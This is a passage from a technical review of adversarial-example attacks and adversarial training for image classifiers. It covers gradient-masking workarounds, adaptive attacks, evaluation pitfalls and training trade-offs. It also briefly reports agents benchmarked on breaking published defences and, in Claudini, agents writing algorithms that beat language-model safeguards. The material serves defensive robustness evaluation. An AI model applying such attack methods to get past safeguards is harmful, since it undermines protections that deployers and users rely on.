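| The loss is still improving at the end | Measure the improvement over the last ten steps | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| The attack fools a substitute model but not the target | Run the altered images through both | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| The attack fails with no limit on the change | Remove the limit on a few images | Change the loss |

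The third problem is a software bug. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four widely used attack libraries returned the last image it reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. Against a defence that randomly transforms its inputs, the original attack had discarded successful examples for 33% of the images. After they fixed the bug, averaged the gradients and gave the attack more steps, accuracy under attack fell from 32% to zero.

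For another defence, a group of networks that vote, the remedy was simply 100 steps of PGD instead of ten, which lowered accuracy from 48% to zero. Defensive distillation, a training method that produces extremely confident outputs, fell from 95% to 1% once the attack used the logits. (Each of these figures comes from only 100 images, but the changes are far larger than the sampling error.)

The checks also showed that the DLR loss was the wrong choice for one defence, which rejects unusual images by treating "adversarial" as an extra class. This defence gives nearly equal scores to all classes on unfamiliar images, which makes the denominator of the DLR loss extremely small. Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 20% with DLR and to 2% with cross-entropy, whereas DLR was the more effective loss on the Atzmon and Pang networks.

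A score that fails a check isn't always badly wrong. Pintor and colleagues tested six robust image classifiers, and on every one Auto-PGD failed on some images even with no limit on how much it could change them. They called all six evaluations unreliable. That seems too strong for adversarially trained networks, since newer attacks have mostly lowered the scores of leading ones by only fractions of a point. When an attack fails with no limit, the cause may be a problem far from the original image that hardly matters when changes are limited to 8/255.

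### Planting an adversarial example

Comparing attacks can't reveal a weakness they all share. A more direct check is to put a known adversarial example within the budget and see whether the attack finds one. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this by replacing the last layer of the network. For each test image, their procedure is as follows:

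1. Sample many altered images well inside the budget, and one or more exactly at its limit.
2. Run them all through the network's existing layers, and train a new last layer to put the inner images in one class and those at the limit in the other.
3. Skip the test image if the new layer can't separate the two groups perfectly. Otherwise, each image at the limit is now an adversarial example by construction.
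4. Run the original attack on this two-class network and record whether it finds any error.
5. Try about the same number of random changes, to see how easy the test is.

The earlier layers stay as they were, so most things in them that block an attack on the real classifier should also block it here. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. (A loss that needs more than two classes, such as DLR, has to be adapted first.)

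The test must also be hard enough. Adding inner images makes it harder, and adding images at the limit makes it easier. On one defence, accuracy was 32.32% under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under Auto-PGD and 0.71% under FAB. As Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder, PGD and Auto-PGD succeeded less often, but FAB still found an error every time.

The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test. One of the 11 was for the defence whose attack had found planted examples only 4% of the time. That defence's published robust accuracy was 60.15%, and the corrected attack reduced it to 1% or less.

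Another defence used a detector to reject suspicious images. For such defences, Zimmermann and colleagues run the test twice. The planted example escapes the detector in the first version, while in the second the attack has to find one that the detector catches. An attack that ignores the detector cannot target such an example. The original attack scored 26% on the first version and 63% on the second. A new attack, which also pushed the image's internal features towards those of an unaltered image, scored 99% and cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

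The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, the attack pushed images away from the network's predicted label instead of the correct label, so when the network was wrong to begin with, the attack could correct its mistake. The planted-example test can't catch this, because the two-class network always starts with the right answer. In the other, the test was too easy, with random changes succeeding more than 75% of the time.

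An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four of the improved attacks failed it even though they had greatly reduced the accuracy of the defences, and an even stronger attack may exist for those defences. All 13 defences turned out to be weaker than reported, so the study shows that the test detects bad evaluations, but it doesn't show how often the test would reject a good one.

### Attacks built for the defence

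An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Carlini and colleagues consider evaluations without one to be of very limited use, because researchers have tuned existing attacks and their default settings only against existing defences. The evaluator should ask why a defence might stop the usual attacks, then build an attack that avoids that obstacle while staying within the defence's threat model. Few defenders did this well even after Carlini and colleagues published their advice in 2019. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 newer defences, and Pintor and colleagues report that all 13 were less robust than claimed.

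The standard technique for an operation such as rounding is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced. The attack runs the real classifier, rounding included, but computes the gradient with the rounding replaced by a smooth function that behaves similarly, often one that returns its input unchanged. In the rounding example, this gives the gradient of the original linear score, $(1, -2, 0.5)$. A single FGSM step of 0.13 then lowers the first and third values and raises the second, which gives exactly the adversarial example $(0.62, 0.63, 0.37)$.

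Pintor and colleagues used BPDA on a defence that applies JPEG compression to each image. The original evaluation had generated attack images against the network without compression, then tested them on the full defence, which kept 74% accuracy. With BPDA and a stronger attack, accuracy fell to 1%. Athalye and colleagues warn that BPDA's substitute function should be used only to calculate the gradient. Using it to compute the output as well made their attacks on two defences far weaker or completely ineffective.

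For a defence that applies a random transformation $t$ to each input, the attacker wants the gradient of the average output. This equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big].$$

The attack can therefore compute the gradient several times at each step and average the results, a method called expectation over transformation. Suppose one entry of the true gradient is 1 and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single sample has the right sign 63% of the time, and the average of 20 samples has the right sign 93% of the time.

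Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step and modified Square Attack to keep a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs. FAB works poorly against randomised defences because it stops as soon as the image crosses the decision boundary, where a little randomness can push it back. On one randomised classifier with a published accuracy of 47.6%, accuracy was 63.07% under FAB and 9.92% under the full set of attacks.

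*Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with an automated testing tool, goes beyond asking for adaptive attacks. It argues that if withstanding a fixed set of attacks doesn't show that a model is safe, every robustness ranking is only temporary. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, the small gains from newer attacks suggest that rankings hold up fairly well, except between close competitors. The warning matters more for a defence that works in a new way, because nobody designed the fixed attacks to test it.

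### Models that clean their inputs or update themselves

Some defences modify the image before classifying it, and others adjust the network's weights for each input. For these defences, the whole procedure that turns an image into a label has to stay fixed, including any cleaning step, update rule and source of randomness. Attacking only the network inside that procedure would test a different classifier.

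A purifier is meant to remove the adversarial change, often by repeatedly moving the image towards something a generative model could have produced. Gradients through such a loop tend to vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues avoid the loop by searching only among images that the purifier would not change. They write the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ produces only such images, and adjust $z$ instead of the pixels. Against one MNIST purifier, this attack would in theory reduce accuracy to zero, but it failed in practice because the purifier works imperfectly. A second attack, using BPDA, reduced accuracy to 55%.

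Diffusion purifiers add random noise to the image and then remove it over many steps, so an attacker faces both randomness and a long computation. *Auto-ART* warns that published robustness figures for these defences can collapse when the evaluator samples the randomness properly.

If a model updates its weights for each image and then resets them, it still applies one fixed procedure, so the attack should include the update. If the updates carry over, the same image may get a different label depending on which images came before it. The evaluator then has to save the model's state and restore it before each attack, or let the attacker also choose the earlier inputs. Models that adapt to a whole batch have a similar problem, since the label of one image can depend on the other images in it.

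Evaluators sometimes attack the unmodified network and test the resulting images on the full defence. Pintor and colleagues found that when AutoAttack failed on an image, it returned the original. If it failed on half of the images, half of the test would use original images, and the defence would get credit for classifying them correctly.

### AI agents as evaluators

Adapting an attack takes an expert who can read a defence's code and rewrite the attack to suit it. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can do this. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified versions from a Google self-study course. The agent gets the code, the budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on these falls below half its accuracy on the unaltered ones. A program can check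 this without judging the agent's method.

In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent on published code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences. It got 31 running correctly, obtained usable gradients for 22, then carried out FGSM on 13 and PGD on 11. When a defence masked its gradients, the agents could sometimes take steps, but they never identified a correct remedy. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it.

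Results had improved by July, when Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published a newer version. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published implementations and 79% of the simplified ones, while a combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. Much stronger models have appeared since, so agents can probably do better now. A perfect score may be impossible, because some of the defences could be robust. On the Mądry network, for example, AutoAttack reduces accuracy from 87.14% to 44.04%.

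Agents can also invent attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), they wrote algorithms that beat existing attacks on language-model safeguards. The paper argues that attacks of this kind should become the minimum standard for testing defences.

Following a written procedure is easier. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave agents a trained medical classifier, patient data and pseudocode for four tests. The agents had to write the code and combine the results into a security score from 0 to 100. Three of the six classifiers diagnosed breast tumours, and the other three predicted deaths in intensive care. Each model had 18 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 matched the reference results within the allowed tolerance in all 18, and GPT-4o did so in 11.

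Matching the reference shows that an agent followed the procedure, but the procedure may be weak. Four of the six classifiers were made of decision trees, so the FGSM test used gradients from a simpler substitute model. Two of these four, both adversarially trained, got perfect FGSM scores. Eniolade acknowledges that the test can't show whether they were robust or the substitute's gradients were useless against them.

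A misleading test result could change a classifier's rating. The adversarially trained tumour classifier scored 90.41, above the 80 points needed for a "production" rating, but 35 of those points came from the FGSM test. Without them, it would score 55.41 and be rated "not recommended".

Another of the four tests walks a patient's data step by step towards the nearest example of the opposite class and counts the steps until the prediction changes, up to a limit of 100. One tumour classifier got a perfect score, so essentially none of its 50 walks changed the prediction before the limit. But the classifier was highly accurate, so a walk that reached the opposite example would almost always change the prediction. The walks had evidently stopped before getting there, and continuing them until they did would have been a simple check.

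## What adversarial training changes in the model

Adversarial training makes a classifier much harder to fool with small changes to its inputs, but it usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. The extent of the protection depends on the attack, norm and perturbation budget used in training.

### The training loop

For an image $x$ with label $y$, the highest loss that any allowed change can cause is

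$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

Standard training minimises the average of $L(\theta, x, y)$ over the training images, while the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues minimises the average of $\phi(\theta)$, the highest loss that any allowed change to an image can produce. If $L$ is cross-entropy and $\phi(\theta)$ is below 0.69 for an image, no allowed change can make the model mislabel it.

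Nobody can compute $\phi$ exactly for a large network, so the trainer approximates it with PGD:

```
for each batch of images X with labels Y:
    Z = result of a PGD attack on X from a random start, theta held fixed
    h = gradient of the average L(theta, Z, Y) with respect to theta
    theta = theta - learning_rate * h
```

Every batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed since the previous batch. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. They saw no need for restarts, since each image gets a new random start each time it comes up in training.

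Running the attack during training adds a lot of computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the computation for a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary step. A variant called free adversarial training needs less computation because it uses each backward pass both to improve the attack and to update the weights, repeating this several times on the same batch.

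### Why the update works, and when it might not

When the weights change, the most damaging change to the image may change too. The training loop ignores this and treats the attacked images as fixed while it updates the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify the shortcut with Danskin's theorem. If the loss is smooth in the weights and a single change $\delta^*$ gives the highest loss, then

$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y).$$

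A tiny change to the weights either leaves the worst-case perturbation $\delta^*$ unchanged or moves it so little that the move adds almost nothing to the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, computed at the attacked image, is therefore the gradient of the worst-case loss.

Real networks don't meet these conditions. ReLU units have a kink at zero, where the loss has no gradient, although Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land exactly on that point. PGD can also stop at a local maximum. The update then lowers the loss around the change PGD found, but a change elsewhere may still produce a higher loss.

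Ties for the highest loss cause another problem. Suppose two allowed changes give losses of $1 + a + b$ and $1 - 2a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are weights that both start at zero. Both losses are then 1, so the attack could return either change. If it returns the first, a gradient step of size 0.1 lowers both weights to −0.1. The first loss falls to 0.8, but the second rises to 1.1, so the worst-case loss rises. Lowering $b$ alone would have reduced both losses.

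Mądry and colleagues state that the gradient at any worst-case change gives a direction that lowers $\phi$. Their proof shows only that moving in the opposite direction raises $\phi$, which doesn't establish the claim when several changes tie for worst. Their main evidence for the method is that, in experiments on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

### Margins, confidence and capacity

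The earlier linear classifier with three inputs shows how adversarial training widens margins. Its score at the example input is 0.7, and the worst change within a budget $\varepsilon$ lowers it by $3.5\varepsilon$, where 3.5 is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Adversarial training therefore computes the loss at a score of $0.7 - 3.5\varepsilon$. The trainer can reduce that loss by raising the original score or shrinking the weights, and either change increases the distance to the nearest error, which starts at $0.7/3.5 = 0.2$.

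Becoming more confident doesn't reduce the adversarial loss on an example if an attack within the budget can cause an error. With a budget of 0.25, the attacked score is −0.175. Multiplying the whole score by 10 would lower the ordinary loss, but it would take the attacked score to −1.75 and raise the adversarial loss. This may be why adversarially trained networks are less confident. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that robust networks typically give the correct class a probability of 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, while standard networks often give it 95% or more.

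Salvatore and colleagues also studied how close an image lies to the wrong classes. They collected images that a network assigned to one class with over 90% confidence and estimated the dimension of the region these images occupy, meaning the number of independent directions in which they vary. For the standard-trained WideResNet, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost any image, so a small change is enough to move the image into it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions of lower dimension, and these regions lay farther from images.

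However, the dimension may partly be another measure of the margin. Each collected image began as random noise, which a gradient search altered until the network was confident. If a slight alteration is enough, the images are still nearly random noise, which varies in every direction, so their measured dimension would be high.

The loss also becomes flatter around each image. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starts and found that the loss levelled off at a much lower value on adversarially trained networks than on networks trained the standard way.

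The first layer of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network has 32 filters but uses only three, each with a single non-zero weight. These three filters subtract a threshold from every pixel and replace negative results with zero, so small changes to dark pixels disappear before they reach the next layer. Mądry and colleagues also tried building such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD still made it misclassify every test image.

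Adversarial training also needs a larger network. A robust classifier has to separate the whole region of allowed changes around each training image, which can take a much more complicated boundary than separating the images alone. When Mądry and colleagues made their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider, clean accuracy rose from 92.7% to 95.2% with standard training and from 79.4% to 87.3% with adversarial training. Some very small MNIST networks learned the digits with standard training but predicted the same class for every image after adversarial training.

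### The cost in clean accuracy

On the wider network, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by 7.9 points. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) estimated the drop in clean accuracy for the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, using published accuracies for standard-trained models. The table covers only models for which Bunzel found a baseline with exactly the same architecture.

| Benchmark | Models | Mean change in clean accuracy |
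|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points |

If robustness didn't matter, someone choosing a model could also pick a better architecture. Compared with the best standard-trained model of any architecture, the robust models average 12.0 points lower on the first benchmark and 17.9 points lower on ImageNet.

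The drop in accuracy from adversarial training depends on the baseline. For WideResNet-28-10, Bunzel uses a published accuracy of 96.0%, but RobustBench's own standard-trained copy scores 94.78%. The adversarially trained version scores 92.44%, which is 3.6 points below the first figure and 2.3 below the second. It was also trained on 20 million generated images that the standard-trained copy didn't have, so the drop could be larger with equal data.

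### Is the cost inherent?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some problems force a choice between accuracy on unmodified data and accuracy under attack. An example based on theirs has two classes, +1 and −1. One input feature equals the correct class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Another 100 features are each weakly informative, equal to 0.3 times the class plus zero-mean random noise with standard deviation 1.

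Averaging the 100 weak inputs gives the right class 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change each input by 0.6 can move the average from +0.3 to −0.3, which reduces accuracy to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong input is 95% accurate with or without the attack, because a change of 0.6 can't turn +1 into a negative number. More data wouldn't remove this conflict between accuracy and robustness, because the most accurate classifier relies on inputs that the attacker can reverse.

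The conflict doesn't arise in every problem. If images from different classes are always more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, their allowed regions don't overlap. A classifier could then label every point in these regions correctly and be perfect under both measures, though it might still be very hard to learn.

TRADES, a training method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, treats the two goals separately. It splits robust error into ordinary errors and images that the classifier gets right until somebody attacks them. For the adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack's total error of 32.7% consists of 7.6% ordinary errors and 25.1% caused by the attack. TRADES trains on the ordinary loss plus a penalty for changing the prediction under attack:

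$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \Delta} D\big(p_\theta(x),\, p_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the network's list of class probabilities, and $D$ measures how much two such lists differ. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on stability, which is supposed to increase robustness but reduce clean accuracy.

That trade-off didn't appear when Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with 50 million generated images (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, AAAI 2025). Raising the penalty weight $\beta$ from 2 to 6 reduced both clean accuracy, from 95.21% to 93.07%, and accuracy under AutoAttack, from 71.22% to 70.69%.

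More training data can improve both figures. With only the real CIFAR-10 training images, the same transformer had a clean accuracy of 77.16% and an accuracy of 56.85% under 40 steps of PGD. When generated images made up 90% of its training data, the figures were 94.40% and 73.77%. (Vision transformers need unusually large amounts of data, so a convolutional network might gain less.)

Much of the accuracy loss in early work therefore came from too little data and networks that were too small. It is still unclear whether this loss can be eliminated. The best standard-trained models score 99.5% on CIFAR-10, according to Bunzel, and Wu and colleagues' best robust model scores 95.76%.

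### Learning the attack instead of the task

Training with a one-step attack such as FGSM would take much less computation, but the network can learn to defeat that attack without becoming robust. Mądry and colleagues trained their wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and tested each version at 8/255.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
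| Against FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Against PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained against FGSM did better on images attacked with FGSM than on unmodified ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its changes, and the range of changes is so narrow that the network can learn to recognise them and infer the label. Starting FGSM from a random point didn't expose this problem, since accuracy was still 95.0%, but the network misclassified every image under PGD.

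One-step training can work when the perturbation budget is small enough for the loss to stay nearly linear. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a one-step attack for most of the training of an ImageNet transformer, followed by a short second stage. The network kept 50.6% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD when the second stage also used a one-step attack, and 52.5% when it used three steps. An evaluator should still test any network trained this way with a many-step attack, because the one-step attack used in training can't reveal weakness against stronger attacks.

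### Robust overfitting

A network trained against PGD can overfit too, by learning to resist attacks on its training images but not on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). Partway through training, accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall while accuracy on attacked training images is still rising. They found that stopping before this decline gave as much robustness as most of the newer training methods of the time.

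The Rice network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 85.34% and an accuracy under attack of 53.42%, almost the same as the original TRADES network's 84.92% and 53.08%. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of early stopping, because the Rice network is twice as wide.

To choose when to stop, trainers can set aside some training images, attack them after each pass through the data, and keep the weights that classify them most accurately. Using the test images for this would inflate the final score. Accuracy on unmodified images can keep improving while robustness gets worse, so checking only those images wouldn't detect the decline.

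The problem seems to shrink with enough data. Wu and colleagues didn't use early stopping, and training their smaller transformer for three times as long raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.31% to 72.52%.

### Budgets and norms absent from training

Adversarial training does not directly teach a model to resist changes larger than those used in training. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 ImageNet architectures at a small budget of 2/255. Their ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 60.59%, which PGD reduced to 31.49% at 2/255, 13.21% at 4/255 and 8.15% at 5/255. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues found that accuracy fell much more sharply just above the training budget of 0.3. The thresholds in that network's first layer may explain this, since a change below a threshold has no effect and a slightly larger one passes through.

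Adversarial training against one norm is also unreliable protection against attacks under other norms. An L2 attacker can make a large change to a single colour value, which never occurs in L-infinity training. This may be why the best L-infinity defence in Scionis and colleagues' rankings did poorly against L2 attacks.

Weak attacks can hide gaps in a network's robustness. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network had good accuracy even at an L2 budget of 4.5, although they had trained it only against L-infinity changes. They tested it with PGD, which follows gradients, and thresholds in a network can leave little gradient to follow. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* used a stronger attack and reported adversarial examples at a median L2 distance of only 1.15 for an adversarially trained MNIST network.

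Some protection carries over to types of change not used in training, and it can improve with scale. Wang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter ImageNet model only against L-infinity changes, and it beat the previous best L2 and L1 results for models trained that way by about 14 and 13 points, respectively. *Auto-ART* tests for uneven protection by attacking ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench at 14 budgets across the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms.

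### Robust models as a source of attacks

An adversarially trained model can also help an attacker fool a different model. Awad and colleagues tested this with transfer attacks on 2,000 images, using four small architectures to create the altered images and eight larger ones as targets. They used a standard-trained and an adversarially trained version of each architecture, so images created with 8 models were tested on 16 others. The attack budget was 16/255, eight times the one used in training.

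Mądry and colleagues had run a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the budget used in training. The table gives the target's accuracy in both studies, so a lower figure means a more successful attack. The figures from Mądry and colleagues are for attacks transferred between separately trained copies of the wide network.

| Altered images made on | Awad, robust targets | Awad, standard targets | Mądry, robust target | Mądry, standard target |
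|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained model | 13.16% | 26.58% | 64.2% | 79.7% |
| Standard-trained model | 48.09% | 32.88% | 86.0% | 0.0% |

Both studies found that images made on a robust model are much better at fooling another robust model. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks rely on the same visible parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, so a change that disrupts those parts affects many networks. Standard-trained networks rely more on texture and fine detail, and the details they use differ more from one network to another.

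The results for standard-trained targets conflict. In the newer study, robust models were slightly better sources of adversarial examples. In the older one, examples from a standard-trained copy of the target fooled it on every image, while those from the robust network had little effect. The older attack had the advantage of an identical architecture and made much smaller changes to the images. A robust source is therefore probably most useful when the target's architecture is unknown and the attacker can make large changes.

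Awad and colleagues warn that widespread adversarial training could make all models easier to attack. Their evidence is limited because the perturbation budget of 16/255 is far larger than their models were trained to resist. The adversarially trained targets also had lower clean accuracy to begin with, at roughly 59% to 69%. Evaluators should include an adversarially trained source model in any transfer test of a robust model.

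### The best results so far

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench was a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% on images attacked at 8/255. Its training used 300 million generated images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

The second-place model, a version of the same network modified with MeanSparse, scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but an adaptive attack reduces its accuracy to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy any accepted evaluation has found, so that a defence can't rank higher by being tuned to resist AutoAttack.

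Wu and colleagues report better results for a larger vision transformer that isn't on the leaderboard, with 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack. They trained it for 10,000 epochs on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. If an epoch is 50,000 images, as is usual for CIFAR-10, training would have taken about 43 hours at the speed they report.

On ImageNet at 4/255, the leading RobustBench model in Bunzel's July 2026 study has a clean accuracy of 78.80% and an attacked accuracy of 62.12%. It is another MeanSparse model, so an adaptive attack might lower its attacked accuracy. An ordinary adversarially trained Swin-L, a type of vision transformer, does about as well, with 79.7% and 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 images in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026).

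The one-billion-parameter model by Wang and colleagues reached 71.0% under AutoAttack in 2024, after training on more than a billion images from the web. To reduce computation, they ran most of the training on smaller images with a one-step attack, then finished with a short stage on full-size images with a three-step attack. In a test on a smaller model, halving the width and height of the images in the first stage cut computation by three quarters and lowered accuracy under PGD by only two points.

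Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slower, as Bartoldson and colleagues predicted in 2024. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated images and fitted formulas that predict adversarial loss from the network's size and the amount and quality of the data. The formulas helped them find more efficient settings, and one network with 79 million parameters beat an earlier one with 267 million by about a point with the same amount of training computation. But the formulas predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best model used.

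Bartoldson and colleagues then tested whether people could do better. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Assuming they would have labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original object, and some seemed to show a different one. The network's "error" on such images may be reasonable, so a perfect score at 8/255 may be neither possible nor desirable.

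The two 90% figures could agree by coincidence. One comes from extending a formula far beyond the data, and the other from three people who worked on the study. The images were also designed to fool the network rather than the people. Since then, Wu and colleagues' vision transformer has raised the best CIFAR-10 result by only 1.3 points.

Newer comparisons with people go beyond small changes to photographs. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four models used to make the pictures matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average had to be near 50% because the two models chose different labels for each picture, so exactly one of them matched each person's choice.

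A fairer test used 17 other robust models that were not involved in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

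## Comparing an undefended model with an adversarially trained one

To judge whether adversarial training was worthwhile, an evaluator has to attack both the resulting model and a standard-trained one and compare the results. The apparent benefit depends heavily on the attack. For one pair of CIFAR-10 networks at a single budget, it is 23, 42 or 86 percentage points.

### The procedure

1. Take two models with the same architecture and training data, so that they differ only in whether training included attacked inputs.
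2. Use one threat model and one set of test inputs for both. Choose several budgets, some below and some above the one used in adversarial training.
3. Freeze both models and record their clean accuracy.
4. Attack the standard-trained model first, to check that the attack works. At the usual budgets, its accuracy should fall to nearly zero.
5. Run a fresh attack on each model, using that model's own weights. The attack should be stronger than the one used in training and should include at least one method of a different kind.
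6. Count an input as broken if any of the attacks succeeds, and report clean and attacked accuracy side by side at every budget.
7. If the conclusion is about the training method rather than two particular models, repeat all this with models trained from several random seeds.

The first step is difficult because many robust architectures have no published standard-trained version. For 94 models, Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a related architecture as the baseline. One of these baselines seems to be far too high. The leading CIFAR-100 model, a WideResNet-70-16, has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, and Bunzel puts its loss from adversarial training at 20.21 points. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, the figure Bunzel uses for the same related network on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. The loss would be only 5.6 points if measured against the 80.75% that Bunzel gives for a WideResNet-28-10 on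 CIFAR-100.

The budget also has to be in the same units for both models. Many networks rescale their inputs before the first layer, for example by dividing each colour value by 0.25. An evaluator who applies a budget of 8/255 after that step allows changes of only 2/255 to the original values.

Testing both models on the same images makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose that, of 1,000 attacked images, only model A classifies 60 correctly and only model B classifies another 40 correctly. Their accuracies differ by two percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about two points. If each model were tested on a separate sample of 1,000 images and had accuracy near 50%, the margin would be about 4.4 points.

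Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a model only with the attack used to train it, since the model may have adapted to that particular attack. They also object to comparing defences attack by attack, which can lead to the useless finding that defence A is better against one attack and defence B against another. Taking the worst result for each image across all the attacks avoids this problem.

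### Why one training run may not be enough

Two networks trained in the same way can differ in robustness because training starts from random weights and shuffles the data. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed. They stopped each one when its test accuracy reached 99.4%, and the final accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. They then ran a leading verification tool on 100 test images per network at an L-infinity budget of 0.007. On average it certified 54.3% of the images, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 points. In 11 earlier papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals, the largest improvement was 9.85 points.

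Attacked accuracy may vary less than certified accuracy, because the tool gave up on an image after five minutes and some networks may have been harder to verify. Le and Cao also measured the spread where the curve is very steep. Average certified accuracy fell from 81.6% at a budget of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a difference of 29 points corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001 in the budget a network can withstand. That is still about a seventh of the budget, even though the networks look identical on clean images.

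With $k$ seeds for each training method and standard deviations $s_0$ and $s_1$ between seeds, the standard error of the difference in average accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_0^2 + s_1^2}{k}}.$$

With three seeds per method and standard deviations of one point, the standard error of the difference between the means is 0.8 points, so a one-point advantage could easily be luck, unlike a 40-point one. An evaluator with only two finished models can still tell which is more robust, but not whether the training method would give the same advantage if the models were trained again.

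### The mistake of reusing adversarial examples

The most common mistake is to attack only the standard-trained model and then test the adversarially trained model on the same altered images. Reusing the images saves time, but they were designed to fool only the standard-trained model, so the comparison is unfair even though both models receive identical inputs.

The wide CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues show how misleading this can be. All attacks in this table have a budget of 8/255.

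| Images | Standard-trained | Adversarially trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 95.2% | 87.3% | −7.9 |
| FGSM, fresh attack on each | 32.7% | 56.1% | +23.4 |
| PGD, 7 steps, fresh attack on each | 4.1% | 50.0% | +45.9 |
| PGD, 20 steps, fresh attack on each | 3.5% | 45.8% | +42.3 |
| PGD, 7 steps, made on a separate standard-trained copy | 0.0% | 86.0% | +86.0 |

The adversarially trained network loses only 1.3 points from its clean accuracy on the reused images, which makes it look almost immune. The direct 20-step attack lowers its accuracy by 41.5 points. The reused images therefore show about 3% of the damage a direct attack can do.

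Two intermediate results from the same study show how the 40.2-point gap between 86.0% and 45.8% breaks down. Accuracy fell by 21.8 points, to 64.2%, when Mądry and colleagues made the images on a separate adversarially trained copy instead of a standard-trained one. It fell another 14.2 points, to 50.0%, when they attacked the network itself with the same seven steps, and the last 4.2 points when they increased the number of steps to 20.

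A linear approximation shows why an attack loses so much of its force on another model. Suppose two linear classifiers have weights of equal size, and the attacker moves every input value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that does most harm to the first. If the two classifiers' weights have the same sign on a share $a$ of the inputs, the change harms the second classifier by

$$2a - 1$$

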